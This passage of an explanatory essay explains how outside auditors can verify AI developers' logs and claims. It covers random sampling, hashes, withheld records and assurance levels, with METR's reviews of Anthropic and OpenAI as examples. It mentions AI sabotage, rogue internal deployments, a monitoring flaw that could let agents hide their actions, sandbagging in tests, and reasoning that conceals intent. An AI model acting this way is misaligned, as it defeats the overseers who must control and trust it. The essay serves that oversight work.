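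The news publishers could also more easily tell if a selected record was missing, because they had the list they had sent to OpenAI. The music publishers could count the pairs to confirm that they had received five million, but they could not tell whether Anthropic had replaced an unfavorable one.

### Sanctions, sworn statements and opposing experts

The threat of punishment was the main protection for both samples. If a party disobeys an order to produce records, the federal rules of civil procedure allow a judge to make it pay the other side's costs, treat disputed facts as proven against it, exclude its evidence or, in extreme cases, decide the whole case against it. These penalties can harm a company far more than a critical audit report would. They are weaker when records have simply been lost. The judge can order measures to repair the harm, but may presume that lost electronic records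 were unfavourable to the party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company that loses logs to a routine deletion schedule may therefore escape the harshest penalties.

Sworn statements put individuals as well as companies at legal risk, because lying in one is a crime. Dukanovic made her statement about the citation under penalty of perjury, and OpenAI submitted two sworn declarations about what its process for removing personal details could and could not do. The opposing side can usually question such witnesses under oath. A developer rarely faces a comparable penalty for a false assurance in a voluntary audit, but a contract could require the engineer who compiled the records to sign a declaration describing how they did it.

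An opposing expert has a reason to look for mistakes that a friendly reviewer might overlook. The publishers' side examined Chen's assumptions and footnotes, and both experts had to say in front of the judge which margins they would accept. But opposing experts also argue for a side. The final sample was five times as large as Anthropic proposed and about a fifth of what the publishers wanted. A neutral statistician might have reached a similar size sooner.

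Litigation is too slow for an auditor who needs to assess a model before its release. The news publishers asked for logs in May 2024, and Stein affirmed the order to produce the sample 20 months later. By then, the newest conversations in the sample were more than a year old.

Judges also order parties to produce only what is relevant to the case. Logs of requests for lyrics and news articles are of little use for finding out whether an internal agent broke into another company's systems, and the restrictions on the data generally prevent safety researchers from using it. The public learns only what the parties put in open filings or say in court. At a hearing in October 2026, a lawyer for the music publishers said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for "synthetic" lyrics in six months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence* does not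 explain whether this was a count or an estimate from the sample. Nine days later, the judge hearing the case complained that she still could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Atkins, 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

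## Judging a published audit

Most people who rely on an audit see only the published report, not the logs or the contract. They can judge how much the report establishes by looking in it for the answers to seven questions.

| Question | A good answer | What to assume if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the population? | The auditor did, by date, system and model, before seeing any data | The findings apply only to the records described |
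| How did the auditor measure coverage? | By tracing items from a source outside the developer's control, with a result and a margin of error | An unknown share of the records is missing |
| When did the developer fix the records? | It gave an outsider their hashes before anyone knew which ones the auditor would read | Someone could have edited them |
| Who drew the sample, and with what randomness? | A published rule and a later public random value determined the sample | The developer chose it |
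| How many selected records did the developer withhold? | The counts of complete, redacted and withheld records add up to the number drawn | Some are missing and may be bad |
| How did the auditor measure reading errors? | Readers searched for planted bad records, and the report gives the share they found | Readers missed some bad records |
| Who could edit the report? | The report gives the terms and describes what the developer removed | The developer approved the text |

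Many reports are vague about how the sample was chosen. "A sample of transcripts" could mean a random draw or whichever transcripts an employee had available. Random sampling makes the findings more useful, so an auditor who used it has a strong reason to say so. A reader should therefore treat an unexplained sample as one the developer chose.

Readers can learn from what an audit report leaves out only if the auditor was free to include it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its monitoring of agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Readers therefore can't infer from the lack of a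 redaction notice in that summary whether anything was redacted. Checking who could edit a report is a sensible first step because the answer affects how to interpret every other gap.

It also helps to check the full report rather than just a summary. In a thread about their August investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, but the full report gives 26 June to 13 July.

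When an audit finds no misconduct in a random sample of records, readers can estimate roughly the highest rate of misconduct still possible by dividing three by the number of records sampled. After a clean random sample of 150, for example, the rate could still be 2%.

### METR's 2025 review of Anthropic

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models committing sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low.

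Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report and a critique by its internal stress-testing team. It also supplied the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy, and unredacted sample data from its alignment assessments, which check for signs that a model has goals its developer did not intend. METR does not say how much sample data it received, who chose it or how. It also does not mention hashes, a count of withheld records or any test of how often its own readers missed a problem.

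These omissions matter less than they would in an audit of logs, because METR was assessing an argument. Anthropic set the scope at two models and nine ways that sabotage might come about, and METR looked for flaws in the reasoning. Readers can use the review as an expert opinion on Anthropic's case, but not as evidence of how often Claude misbehaved in records METR never saw. METR also advised Anthropic to put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, so that claims of having found nothing concerning would be more convincing.

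METR tested Anthropic's honesty mainly by asking questions. It gave the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that no version of the model had deliberately performed badly in tests. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By publication it had interviewed one, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten relevant employees had known that an answer was false, interviewing one relevant employee at random would have missed it 90% of the time.

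The questions did uncover one mistake. Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning regardless of what it intends to do. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Finding the mistake depended on Anthropic's willingness to look again. METR could not directly verify some of the company's other answers, such as its estimates of how much more computing, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer model.

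When METR announced the review, it said it had to assume on many points that Anthropic was answering in good faith. It added that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The executive summary contains no such warning, so someone who reads only the summary would not know how much depended on Anthropic's honesty.

The review is much more detailed about who could edit it. Anthropic checked the text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR reports that the check led to no changes. METR also compared the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's own report. It confirmed that the public version marked each cut, judged the cuts justified on balance, and identified the only ones that were material to its assessment.

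### Reviews in 2026

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered four companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to specific non-public information, such as how the companies used those models internally. METR calls it a "rogue deployment" when agents operate by themselves without anyone knowing. It judged it plausible that agents inside the companies could have started a small one and had a motive to do so.

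METR tested internal models itself, so it produced some of the transcripts and a company could not hand-pick those. The companies could still influence this evidence by supplying a different version of a model. Evidence about internal use is easier to hand-pick because it comes from the companies' own records, so readers need to know whether METR or the companies decided which "specific" information to include.

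METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve non-public evidence for publication, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. This approval step could make the published evidence look more reassuring than the full evidence. The companies had little reason to select evidence for the report's conclusion, because it was unfavourable to them, but a reassuring conclusion under the same terms would deserve more suspicion.

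In October, METR published a short *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August 2026 report. The reviewers say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. A veto still affects how readers should count favourable reviews, because if a company can block a review without anyone knowing, the published ones are a curated sample.

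In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table further down lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

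Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster too. That may be a good reason for the redactions, but outsiders still have to take the estimate largely on METR's word.

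Redaction rights did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

McCandlish says that the November work began well before Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and is separate from it. The summer pilot at OpenAI is therefore the better example of a review by people working inside a company. Its evaluators had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and they found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production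 safeguards, but CNA reports that they had not verified the fixes.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, to which several METR employees contributed, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit that mainly covers one system. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The paper calls this level the peak of practice as of January 2026 and recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
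- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, including samples of training and testing logs. The auditor relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, with fewer assumptions taken on trust and a fuller examination of the company's systems and processes.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification that can rule out materially significant deception by the company.

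Auditors need deeper access at higher levels. Depending on the audit, this can include the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, every favourable finding therefore depends on the company not having deceived the auditor about anything important.

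The levels in the table below are estimates based on how each review has been described, not ratings by METR.

| Review | What the company supplied | What the reviewers found out for themselves | The company's power over the published text | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, Anthropic, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample data, checklist answers | One employee interview | Review before publication, no changes made | AAL-1 |
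| Frontier Risk Report, four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, specific non-public information | Results of their own tests on the models | Approval of non-public evidence | AAL-1, with parts of AAL-2 |
| Incident investigation, OpenAI, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | Authors of 99 out of 100 random messages | Redaction, with important cuts noted | AAL-1, with parts of AAL-2 |
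| Review of one Risk Report section, Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal Risk Report | Nothing beyond that report | Veto and redaction, neither used | AAL-1 at most |
| Embedded pilot, OpenAI, October 2026 | Code, documentation, access to some staff | New vulnerabilities in the monitoring system | Redaction that the reviewers could not disclose | AAL-1 |
| Research speed assessment, Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data over about 11 weeks | Interviews with staff | Redaction of most of the key evidence, which METR disclosed | AAL-1, with parts of AAL-2 |

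The Frontier Risk Report has the broad scope of AAL-2, since it covered internal use at four companies. The August investigation covered only one incident, but METR tested whether the company's data was complete. The November assessment lasted months and used extensive non-public data, most of which the company supplied.

An audit's level describes the audit as a whole, not how the auditor got each sample. An AAL-2 audit could use transcripts that the developer picked, while a narrow AAL-1 audit could use a fair random draw. Readers therefore need the answers to the seven questions as well as the level.

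### Two model statements of assurance

An auditor can put the most important answers in a short statement beside the main finding. Suppose the developer in the running example chose 200 transcripts itself. An accurate statement might read:

> The developer chose 200 transcripts of agent runs from November 2026 and gave them to the auditor without explaining how it chose them. The auditor read them all and found no serious misconduct. In a separate test, the auditor's readers recognised 140 of 200 staged examples of misconduct, so they may have missed some in these transcripts. The auditor did not establish how many runs took place in November, how common misconduct was in the other runs, or whether anyone edited the transcripts before delivery. The developer had the right to remove confidential information from this statement and removed nothing.

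If the auditor had instead drawn 200 transcripts from a complete list and the developer had withheld two, the statement could establish much more:

> The auditor defined the population as all agent runs on the developer's systems in November 2026. The developer listed 10,000. The auditor picked 300 actions at random from outside companies' logs, and each traced back to a run on the list. On 1 December, the developer deposited hashes of all 10,000 transcripts with three independent organisations. On 2 December, a public random value selected 200 of them under a rule that the auditor had already published. The developer produced 198, all of which matched their hashes, and withheld two on legal advice. The auditor found no serious misconduct in the 198. In a separate test, its readers recognised 140 of 200 staged examples of misconduct. After counting both withheld transcripts as bad and allowing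 for missed cases, the auditor is about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the listed transcripts show serious misconduct of the kinds tested. The auditor did not establish that misconduct never occurred, that every run left a trace in the outside logs, or that the transcripts were accurate when the system wrote them. The findings do not cover runs after November. The developer had the right to remove confidential information from this statement and removed nothing.

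The limit is as high as 5%, even though the auditor found no misconduct, partly because it allows for the withheld transcripts and for misconduct the readers missed. If the readers never missed anything and the withheld transcripts didn't matter, 198 clean transcripts would give a limit of 1.5%. Counting the two withheld transcripts as bad raises it to 3.1%. The readers found 140 of 200 staged examples, so their recognition rate could be as low as 63%, and dividing 3.1% by that rate gives 4.9%. If the developer released the two transcripts and the readers found nothing in them, the limit would fall to about 2.4%.

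The statement about the chosen sample gives no such percentage, because a sample that the developer picked provides no basis for one.

Either statement can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings come with explicit assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. In this example, the auditor could name the models that ran in November and warn readers not to apply the result to later ones.

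### Do careful statements give false comfort?

A careful statement may make a weak audit look stronger than it is, and many people will remember only that an outside auditor found no misconduct. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that he has seen auditors of large computer systems report real findings from the areas they had time to reach. He called the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Hashes, random draws and confidence figures could add to the problem by impressing readers who don't know what these methods leave out.

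News coverage suggests this is a real risk. Scripps News opened its story on METR's November assessment with the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. It didn't explain until much further down that redactions had limited what METR could report.

But leaving out the limits would probably give readers more false comfort. If a developer announces that outside experts read 200 transcripts and found no misconduct, many people will assume the experts chose the transcripts. The second sentence of the first model statement corrects that assumption. The statement also gives critics like Krell something specific to demand, such as a full list of runs. Tom's Guide likewise argues that evaluators need to be able to explain what they couldn't check.

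Disclosing an audit's limits works as a defence only if readers see them along with the finding. METR put its redaction notice at the top of its November assessment, where it is easier to find than a warning in a separate announcement. Developers can also quote a favourable finding and omit the limits, so an auditor's contract could require the company to reproduce the full statement whenever it cites the result.

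A report that lists its gaps can look worse than one that mentions none, so a developer could prefer auditors who disclose less. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and a standard report structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. If every report also had to answer the same seven questions, readers would notice if one was left unanswered. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo has already promised that each of its two reports on OpenAI will list the questions it could not assess.
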